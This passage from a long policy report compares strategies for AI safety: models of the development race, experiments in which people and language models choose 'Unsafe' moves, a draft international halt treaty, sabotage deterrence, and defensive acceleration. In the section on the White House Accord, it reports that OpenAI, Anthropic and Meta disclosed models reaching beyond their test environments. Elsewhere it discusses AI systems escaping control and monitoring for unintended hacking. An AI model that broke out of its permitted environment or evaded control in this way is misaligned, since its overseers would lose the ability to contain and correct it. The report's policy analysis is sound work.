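| Best common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Arriving early doesn't affect who wins | 55 months | 12% |
| Best common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is the research share that would maximize the labs' joint payoff. Racing labs go faster than they would under this rule because each lab ignores the harm its speed does to the other labs' prospects, which Gan calls the hazard externality, and because arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize.

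Gan compares these forces by asking how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a lab accepts it. For N racing labs, the answer is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly early arrival affects the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. In the main scenario this comes to about 8.3% a month. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 points, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for the prize for 7.5. Under a common rule only the 0.25% remains.

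The contest and the hazard externality amplify each other, so the share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39%. The average of the two orders is 65%, but it falls to 44% when Gan assumes that racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%.

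These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would put half their computing power into capability research. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a fast race, not whether it is that strong. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ produces the assumed race. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, though the survey questions weren't specifically about a full-speed race.

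The best common rule would also nearly halt capability research, giving it only 0.06% of computing power. The version with at most a year's delay is a more realistic guide to what an agreement might achieve, and it still leaves a 47% risk.

In this model, slowing one lab reduces risk much less than slowing all of them. If a single lab slows to the common rule's pace, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction achieved when the rule binds all three labs. A voluntary pledge to slow down wouldn't last, since each lab would gain by speeding up again. The White House Accord of September 2026 wouldn't slow the race in this model either, because it requires safety audits but lets each company choose its own speed.

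Gan also considers what happens if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so the labs slow to the coordinated pace without a rule requiring it. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

Better alignment research still helps a great deal in a race, but labs offset part of the gain by going faster. If safety research became twice as productive and labs kept to their original speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 32%. Racing labs would speed up, so the risk would fall only to 44%. On these assumptions, it would take far more alignment progress to reduce risk as much as a common rule would.

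### Would a bigger catastrophe deter anyone?

Fudenberg and Koh's result is somewhat reassuring, since a high enough risk can stop the race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a high risk may not stop it, because a catastrophe that hits everyone can leave each player's decision unchanged.

In a simplified example, a developer expects its rival to deploy a powerful system soon, and either company's system would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. Success is worth 100 to whoever deploys first and nothing to the other, and a catastrophe is worth −1,000 to each. Deploying first is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −450, and waiting is worth −500. The risk of catastrophe lowers both values by the same amount, so deploying first is better by 50 however bad the catastrophe would be. But both developers would do better if neither deployed,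 because each would then get 0.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which rational players deploy despite an expected loss. The region widens as the catastrophe gets worse, because the expected loss grows and the reason to go first stays the same. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters would not work as warnings, because they would not reduce the prize for going first.

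This cancellation, and therefore Tan's conclusion, depends on the rival being equally dangerous whether or not the developer waits. Suppose instead that waiting eases the pressure on the rival, which then takes more care and lowers its risk to 40%. Waiting is now worth −400, which beats −450, and its advantage grows with the size of the catastrophe.

Tan contrasts the result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation is stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Players in that model choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's are already racing and assume their rival will accelerate. If each model is right about the stage it describes, agreement is easier before the race than during it. That supports starting with coordination, even for someone who thinks alignment is the harder problem.

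Tan proposes changing the payoffs by sharing the prize, for example through clauses that oblige the winner to distribute windfall profits, and by making developers liable for unsafe deployment. Tan argues that the threat of liability would deter developers even though nobody could collect damages after human extinction, because a developer can't tell in advance whether a misaligned system would cause an existential disaster or a smaller one after which courts still function.

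### What people and language models did in a simulated race

Equilibrium models describe what rational players would do, while *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. The researchers recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies, and 340 completed the experiment. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

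The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. But a winner that had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

People chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The data didn't support the researchers' predictions that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60% and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The scoring may partly explain why raising the maximum had so little effect. Against a rival who always chose Safe, choosing Unsafe in one round out of nine would turn a tie into a win. Even at the 90% maximum, this doubled the prize for a 10% chance of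 losing everything.

The claim in the paper's title rests on fairly weak evidence from an exploratory analysis. In rounds after both players had chosen Safe, one statistical model found that players who were further behind chose Unsafe more often (p = 0.048), but the effect was not significant in a nearly identical model (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated relation was reversed, with players who were further behind choosing Unsafe less often.

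The rival's last move was a better predictor. In the simpler models, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had just chosen it. Even this effect was only borderline significant (p = 0.057) in the preregistered type of analysis, which allows for lasting differences between pairs. Still, it fits the idea that players match each other, in which case restraint might spread just as carelessness does.

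The experiment's design limits what it can show about AI. Every player had a rival, so the experiment had no comparison group without competition. A setback also hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt the loser and everyone else too.

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) repeated the race with seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Humans chose it 56% of the time.

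The models responded differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 33% of its decisions when it was last and 20% when it was leading, but this pattern reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as more willing to take risks. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 84% to 87% of the time in every position. Switching the executive's description from the most cautious to the most daring raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

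The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The results are better evidence of how strongly prompts steer language models than of how competing companies behave. Together, the two experiments add little support for the claim that falling behind makes developers reckless, and somewhat more for the claim that developers copy each other.

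### Does safety really cost speed?

Armstrong and colleagues build the alignment tax into their scoring, where each unit of safety reduces competitiveness by one unit. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) lets the size of the tax vary. In its model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A parameter θ measures how quickly safety gets harder to achieve as performance improves. If θ is low or negative, there is little or no tax. This may be the case for self-driving cars, since few people would buy one that performs well but isn't safe.

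The size of θ determines whether cheap computing power is dangerous. Let α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to extra computing power. When developers are identical, higher computing prices make them safer only if θ is greater than α/β. If α and β are both 0.5, that threshold is 1. Doubling the computing power a developer uses for both safety and performance then lowers its odds of avoiding a disaster by about 29% if θ is 2, but raises them by about 19% if θ is 0.5.

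Jensen and colleagues also examine subsidizing one developer to help it win, as an alternative to agreement. A large enough subsidy puts that developer so far ahead that it can adopt almost any level of safety and still win. Smaller subsidies are riskier. Where the trade-off between safety and performance is steep, bringing a weaker developer level with a stronger one encourages both to sacrifice safety for performance. Subsidizing a "responsible" developer typically helps if it is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but often makes things worse if it is only somewhat more so.

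Some alignment methods, such as using the advice data from Kutasov and colleagues, seem to have almost no alignment tax, so a company in a hurry has no reason to skip them. Other methods, such as the repeated retraining in Anthropic's bumpers plan, take a lot of time, and in Gan's model the delay itself provides the safety. Racing mainly threatens these slower methods. If alignment turns out to need only low-tax methods, the case for putting coordination first is much weaker, although misuse and war would still be reasons to coordinate.

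Firms may race even when the winner doesn't take everything, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the risk is low. In Gan's main scenario, a lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has only a 55% chance of winning. But the prize strongly affects how bad the race gets. Gan's estimate of the risk falls from 75% to 49% when arriving early matters half as much, and Tan's argument holds only if the runner-up gets almost nothing.

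Negotiators can therefore work on reducing enmity as well as limiting the speed of development. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader with the same slim lead of 0.1 can choose total safety once enmity falls to 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, all of which make losing less painful. A credible promise to share the benefits might therefore improve safety as much as a large lead would.

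The case for slowing down also depends on whether the delay makes AI safer. In Gan's model, if safety research produces no new knowledge, each month of delay only prolongs people's exposure to dangerous systems, and even the best common rule wouldn't slow the labs down.

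## Can states and AI companies coordinate in time?

A coordination-first plan works only if every developer that could build superintelligence holds back and can check that the others are doing the same. The arrangement has to start before anyone builds superintelligence and last until someone knows how to build it safely. Companies can't do this alone because they can't inspect their foreign rivals or make them stop. The most ambitious plans therefore rely on states.

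A single state couldn't do it either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are for reaching the leaders' current position. Reaching superintelligence would take longer, though nobody knows by how much.

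### How a halt would work

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wrote the draft in 2025. They think developers are not on track to solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence, and that stopping is the only acceptable response. Under their agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition through an Executive Council. Other powerful states could join the council, but the MIRI team wants few parties to have a say over changes so that the rules can keep up with the technology.

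The rules for training an AI model depend on how many arithmetic operations the training takes:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |

The agreement would set a low limit on the computation used to train a model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one with that much computation.

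The coalition would enforce the limits by controlling specialized AI chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The threshold is so low because larger clusters could reach the limits quickly. At roughly 10^15 useful operations per second per chip, 16 chips would take about a week to reach the lower limit and about two years to reach the upper one. A hidden cluster of 1,600 chips, costing around $50 million, would reach the upper limit in a week. Inspectors could therefore tolerate missing a few stray chips, but they would need to find any cluster of that size, even though it would fit in an ordinary warehouse.

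To find the chips, states would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity-use data, intelligence, whistleblower tips and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips might later replace some inspections and allow more freedom to use the chips for safe purposes.

The agreement would also ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. The MIRI team dislikes this part but considers it unavoidable, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Governments would check compliance through interviews with researchers, whistleblower programs and intelligence gathering. Inspectors would also examine the medium-sized training runs the agreement permits, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of banned research.

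If a state refused to join or broke the rules, the coalition would cut off its supply of chips and chipmaking equipment, then apply diplomatic pressure and sanctions. As a last resort, members could disrupt the offending project. The halt might last decades. It could end once alignment researchers had years of successes, experts agreed that their methods worked on superintelligence, and a cautious, internationally monitored project was ready to resume.

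The MIRI team acknowledges major drawbacks. People would go without some of AI's benefits, inspections might leak secrets, and the United States would give up its lead. Governments could also abuse powers to monitor computing and track researchers. The team replies to the worry about abuse that the present course could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence, with very little public oversight.

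### An off switch and three alternatives

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared a halt with the main alternatives. Both also worked on the draft agreement. They separate the halt itself from what they call an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development on demand. Their other scenarios are a US national project that races to control AI worldwide, a "light-touch" world in which private companies continue with little regulation, and a world in which states slow each other down by threatening sabotage. They rate four risks in each:

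| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

A national project scores badly because it has to succeed at so many things. The government would need to stay ahead of its rivals without provoking a war, avoid building misaligned systems, turn its technical lead into dominance, and prevent anyone from using that dominance to seize power. Barnett and Scher have seen no credible account of how the light-touch world could last, since governments will probably step in once AI becomes important enough to their armies and economies.

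These ratings are judgments by two people who regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. A reader who thinks alignment is fairly easy would rate the national project and the light-touch world better. The low ratings for a halt also seem to describe one that holds, but a government choosing a strategy has to consider attempts that fail. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% without a halt and 10% with a successful one. An attempt with a one-in-five chance of success lowers the overall risk to 42% if failure leaves the risk at 50%. But if a failed attempt raises the risk to 60%, for example by driving development into secret military projects, the overall risk is 50%, the same as with no attempt.

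The case for the Off Switch is stronger than the case for the halt because the Off Switch doesn't require anyone to decide now that AI development must stop. A government that doubts the danger of misalignment might still want a way to respond to a terrorist threat or an AI system that has escaped control. But the Off Switch requires most of the same chip tracking and inspections as the halt, so governments would face much of the political difficulty before deciding whether to stop.

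### Could each side check the other?

The most common objection is that the United States and China don't trust each other. The draft agreement anticipates that each government will assume the other is hiding chips, so it lets each use its own intelligence services to verify compliance, instead of relying on declarations or a neutral inspector.

The history of arms control supports this reply up to a point. The United States and the Soviet Union were still rivals when they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987, but they destroyed 2,692 missiles under it and inspected each other's sites. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program after signing it. Rivals can therefore keep an agreement if they can check each other's compliance, but goodwill alone is much less reliable.

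AI would need stricter checks than missiles did, though. Hiding ten nuclear warheads from a rival with more than a thousand would have gained a country very little, but hiding 1,600 AI chips for a year could let it train a model with about 12 times the computing power used for DeepSeek-R1 while everyone else stayed below the limit. Cheating would be less attractive if leaders believed that a secret superintelligence would probably escape their control too. Alignment research could therefore reduce the need for strict verification by producing better evidence of that danger.

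Hidden chips are already a serious problem. Tracking only new production isn't enough, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if their share of the world's total is shrinking. In 2025, the MIRI team thought large secret state-run AI facilities probably didn't exist yet, but expected governments to have more reason to build them over time. Smuggling adds to the problem. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips, according to PBS News.

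Smuggling under today's export controls is an imperfect guide to smuggling under a treaty. The United States is now trying to keep chips from a country whose government wants them. Under a halt, both governments would have a reason to find illegal chips, and each could ask the other to explain a suspicious data center. That cooperation would help a lot against private smugglers, but much less if one of the governments was itself hiding chips.

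Better algorithms may be harder to deal with than smuggling. The MIRI team cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, five years into a halt, a training run at the legal limit would produce a model that would have needed 243 (3^5) times as much computing at the start. The coalition would have to keep lowering its limits until it was monitoring consumer computers, which may be impossible and which the team considers morally undesirable. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing required about sevenfold.

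That is why the draft bans research, but AI progress since 2025 has made such a ban harder to enforce. The draft relies on governments keeping track of the people with the skills to do the forbidden research, who number only in the thousands or tens of thousands. But AI systems already lead some of this research, including about a quarter of it at Anthropic, by the company's own estimate. A government could interview every leading researcher and still miss work that AI systems were doing in a data center.

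The MIRI team had warned that once an AI system can automate much of AI development, limits on training are no longer enough, and inspectors must also monitor what people do with finished models. A halt agreed in 2027 would therefore probably need to be more intrusive than the one in the draft. This makes the plan less practical, but it also means that waiting makes things harder for anyone who may want a halt later.

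### Treaties that lapse

Even a well-verified agreement can end. Under a 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 under a new president, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping its commitments, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, reached its set expiry date in February 2026, after 15 years.

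AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) describes one obstacle to a new nuclear arms treaty. President Trump wants the treaty to include China, but China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. A country that is behind in AI might likewise object to a freeze that preserved the leader's advantage. The draft agreement partly avoids this problem by setting one ceiling for everyone, below what leading developers in the United States and China have already reached. But the United States would still keep its better existing models and its larger stock of chips.

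Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks. Their governments have decades of experience with nuclear agreements. If they can't yet arrange to negotiate about weapons whose danger nobody disputes, they seem unlikely to agree to halt AI soon.

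Supporters of a halt can reply that even a temporary one is worthwhile. If an agreement had a constant 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would last 20 years on average and have about a 36% chance of lasting at least that long. Alignment researchers could do a lot in that time, but only if they can make progress without studying more powerful models. The *AI 2040* plan, which proposes a verified slowdown instead of a full halt, depends on similar estimates of how long a deal would hold.

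But an AI halt could end more suddenly than an arms treaty. The draft lets countries keep their chips, so a government that withdrew could soon begin a large training run. The MIRI team considered shutting down existing chips and the factories that make them, which might force a country that withdrew to spend a decade or more rebuilding and give others time to intervene. The team chose the looser version to preserve safe uses of AI and make the agreement easier to accept.

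### Threatening sabotage

States might restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, with physical attacks on data centers. A government that expected this would have little reason to try.

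Deterrence of this kind doesn't require a treaty or any trust, but it does require states to know roughly how close their rivals are to success. Let p be the chance, as a government sees it, that a rival's project will give the rival lasting dominance. Let L be what the government would lose in that case, and C the cost of sabotage, including any retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile if

pL > C, or p > C/L.

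If L is 100 and C is 20, the government attacks once it thinks the chance is above 20%. Suppose the rival puts the chance at 10% and so believes it can safely continue, while the government puts it at 30%. The government then attacks when the rival doesn't expect it. This mistake is less likely with nuclear deterrence, because a country retaliates after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, governments would strike first, based on intelligence about a training run.

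Barnett and Scher think the threat can keep the peace only while states can clearly see and disrupt each other's AI projects. Both conditions probably held in 2025, when training a leading model required thousands of chips, but better algorithms could change that. Security at the AI companies would also need to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for foreign governments to observe and disrupt the companies' work.

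The threat of sabotage is therefore a better substitute for trust than for verification. It may be most useful for getting states to negotiate, since a government that fears attack has a reason to let inspectors confirm that it isn't racing. The draft agreement also keeps sabotage in reserve, but its members would agree in advance on what counts as a violation.

### Political will and the White House Accord

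The MIRI team wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to accept a halt. The team expects this to change if leaders come to understand the danger, and proposes starting with less demanding steps. But, as in Tan's model, a leader who understands the danger may still race if the rival seems certain to continue. Both governments therefore have to become willing to halt at about the same time, and each has to know that the other is willing.

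The response to a series of safety failures in 2026 gives some idea of how much will there was to coordinate. On 29 September, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. No Chinese developer signed it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's answer to those failures.

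*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord that calls for four layers of checks. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone and make sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

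The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the accord mentions no consequences for a company that breaks it, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who signed it, called it "a start".

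Such a pact is arguably better than waiting for an international deal that may never come, but it is a weak reason to stop pursuing one. Companies can begin the audits now, and a company that has already opened its training runs to an outside auditor would find it easier to admit a treaty inspector. But the pact limits neither capability nor speed, so it leaves the race as it was. And since auditors need not publish anything, a company can't easily tell whether its rivals are complying.

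The accord does suggest that governments could add binding rules later, and some already have. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that from January 2027 New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California's similar law took effect in January 2026. The European Union goes further. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) reports that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover.

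These laws show that governments can bind the leading companies despite the pressure to race. They also give regulators practice in examining models and handling incident reports, which an Off Switch would need. But they are much closer to the accord than to a halt, because none of them caps the scale of training and the two American laws mostly require disclosure.

### Talks between governments

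Governments at the United Nations discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years before agreeing in Geneva, on 21 November 2026, to start drafting rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to produce a text, and that governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The work would finish in late 2028 at the earliest. In some of the independent forecasts that the MIRI team cites, AI automates its own research and development by then. A halt that has to go through a similar process will probably come too late, which is a good argument for the draft's small council led by two countries.

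The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time. Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wanted the two countries to share methods for testing AI systems.

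The warning channel is a modest step, and much of it is still undefined. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff it, which incidents would count, or what either government should do after a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. This risk also matters for deterrence, because a state that expects sabotage is more likely to mistake an accident for it.

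Trump and Xi reached limited agreement on AI at their November meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but he described no way to check this (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The same week, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

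EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, at the same gathering, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety while Trump opposed global regulation. Xi's call is weak evidence that China is ready for a halt and that only the United States stands in the way. Calling for coordination is easy until someone proposes inspections, and a country with fewer advanced chips has an obvious interest in slowing the leader. But an American offer to negotiate would at least test whether Xi meant it.

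The record so far fits both the skeptics' view that a halt is out of reach for now and the MIRI team's view that states can begin with confidence-building measures. A warning channel and shared testing methods are the sort of early steps the team's staged plan calls for. They are still very far from the full agreement, since neither government has publicly offered to let the other inspect a single data center. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests requirements that developers must meet before releasing a system as a more reachable next topic.

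A breakdown over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks, because the first dialogue took place within the trade negotiations. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi expect to meet again before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

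## What is the case for building society's defenses first?

The argument for building defenses first is that treaties and alignment methods protect people only from the developers who adopt them. Once one company has built a system with a dangerous ability, others learn to build something similar for less money, and within months or years the ability reaches people who want to cause harm. If restrictions can only delay this spread, people's safety will eventually depend on how well society can withstand attacks.

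### How dangerous abilities spread

The cost of matching a given AI system falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required.

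Safeguards are hard to maintain across that many developers. If each of 29 organizations had a 2% chance per year of leaking a dangerous model or releasing it without protection, the chance of at least one such failure in a given year would be about 44%.

The Chinese company Moonshot recently tried restraint at the source. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, at a time when, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports, fears of AI-powered hacking were growing. K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download and run it, and nobody can recall the copies. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives results from Moonshot's test of how well models exploit real software flaws:

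| Open-weight model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Moonshot met its goal of not extending what freely available models can do, since DeepSeek's model still scores higher. The removal also doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed. But it erased only about a sixth of K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3, and an attacker can still download a far better hacking tool than K3 from either company.

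Removing data probably has limited effect because hacking skill comes largely from general ability. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model became able to exploit software flaws through improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, although Anthropic did not explicitly train it to do so. A developer can't remove those improvements without making the model worse at ordinary work.

Restrictions can still be useful. Reaching a given level of AI ability gets cheaper over time, but the most advanced systems at any moment come from a few developers, whom governments can regulate. Bernardi and colleagues accept that such rules may remain feasible, but think society must also prepare for everyone having the abilities of earlier systems.

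### Stopping harm further down the line

Bernardi and colleagues call this kind of preparation "adaptation": reducing the harm from AI without changing which abilities exist or who has them, much as a sea wall reduces flood damage without changing the climate. They divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops an ability, the ability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation addresses the last three stages.

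One example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing personal emails that trick a weapons manufacturer's staff into giving up secret files.

- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company can hide its employees' contact details, and governments can threaten punishment.
- Defense makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff to spot such emails and let very few people open the most sensitive files.
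- Remedy limits the damage after a success. The company can keep false documents among the real ones, so that a foreign buyer can't rely on what the thief sells.

Avoidance, defense and remedy can together remove most of the harm even if no single layer is very good. If avoidance prevents half of the attempts, defense stops 80% of the rest, and remedy halves the damage from those that succeed, only 5% of the original harm remains. Because avoidance doesn't have to stop every attempt, Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation can preserve more of AI's benefits. Removing virology from a model might hinder a bioterrorist, but it would also hinder students and scientists fighting disease.

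In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that a model asked to write an email often can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because the text may be the same. An email filter or web browser can check where the message came from and where its links lead, so it is better placed to stop the fraud. They prefer this kind of resilience to nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands, which they argue concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

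Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adjust. But slow adoption can also hurt defenders. A criminal can use a new model the day it is released, while a hospital may take years to replace its software. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. A defense-first plan needs governments and companies to respond much faster than that.

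### Defensive acceleration

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that people try to influence the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up protective ones and delaying dangerous ones. This idea, known as differential technology development, doesn't require anyone to stop a technology forever. For example, a vaccine that scientists can redesign in days is much more useful if it arrives a year before AI can design viruses than a year after.

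Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, built a broader program on this idea in a 2023 essay. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) calls the program "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The original essay covers four kinds of defense: robust physical infrastructure, protection against disease, computer security, and protection against deception. *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024) introduced a one-day summit that also covered neurotechnology, longevity and decentralized AI. According to 80,000 Hours, the 2023 essay inspired the startup incubator Entrepreneur First to launch a program for companies that build defensive technology.

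Decentralization is an important part of Buterin's plan. He wants many independent groups to protect themselves with tools that are of little use for attacking anyone. A world government with total surveillance might also prevent attacks, but everyone's safety would then depend on whoever controlled it.

It isn't always obvious in advance which tools will help defenders more than attackers. Fuzzers are programs that feed random data into software to make it fail. When programmers first used them at scale, some people feared that attackers would benefit. Anthropic notes that attackers did find more flaws with them, but that fuzzers are now an essential part of protecting open-source software. The company expects AI to help defenders more in the long run too, although the advances that make a model better at patching flaws also make it better at exploiting them.

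### Using the time before an ability spreads

Greg Brockman's "defenders window" for hacking is the time between when a developer trains a model with strong hacking skills and when attackers get something similar. Bernardi and colleagues suggest lengthening this window through staged release, in which a developer gives access to a few users first, then gradually to more.

Anthropic's search of open-source software is a good test of how much defenders can do in such a period. The company used Claude models, including an early snapshot of Mythos Preview, to find flaws and report them to the programmers who maintain the software. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives the results up to May, and Anthropic (2026) the results up to November:

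| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

AI is clearly good at finding flaws, since the security firms had confirmed 94% of those they had checked by November, but people can't keep up. Between May and November, maintainers received about 21 new reports a day and fixed about three flaws a day. The backlog of unfixed flaws grew from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500, and at that pace clearing it would take almost four years even if no more reports arrived. Anthropic warned in May that checking, disclosure and patching were becoming the new bottleneck, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

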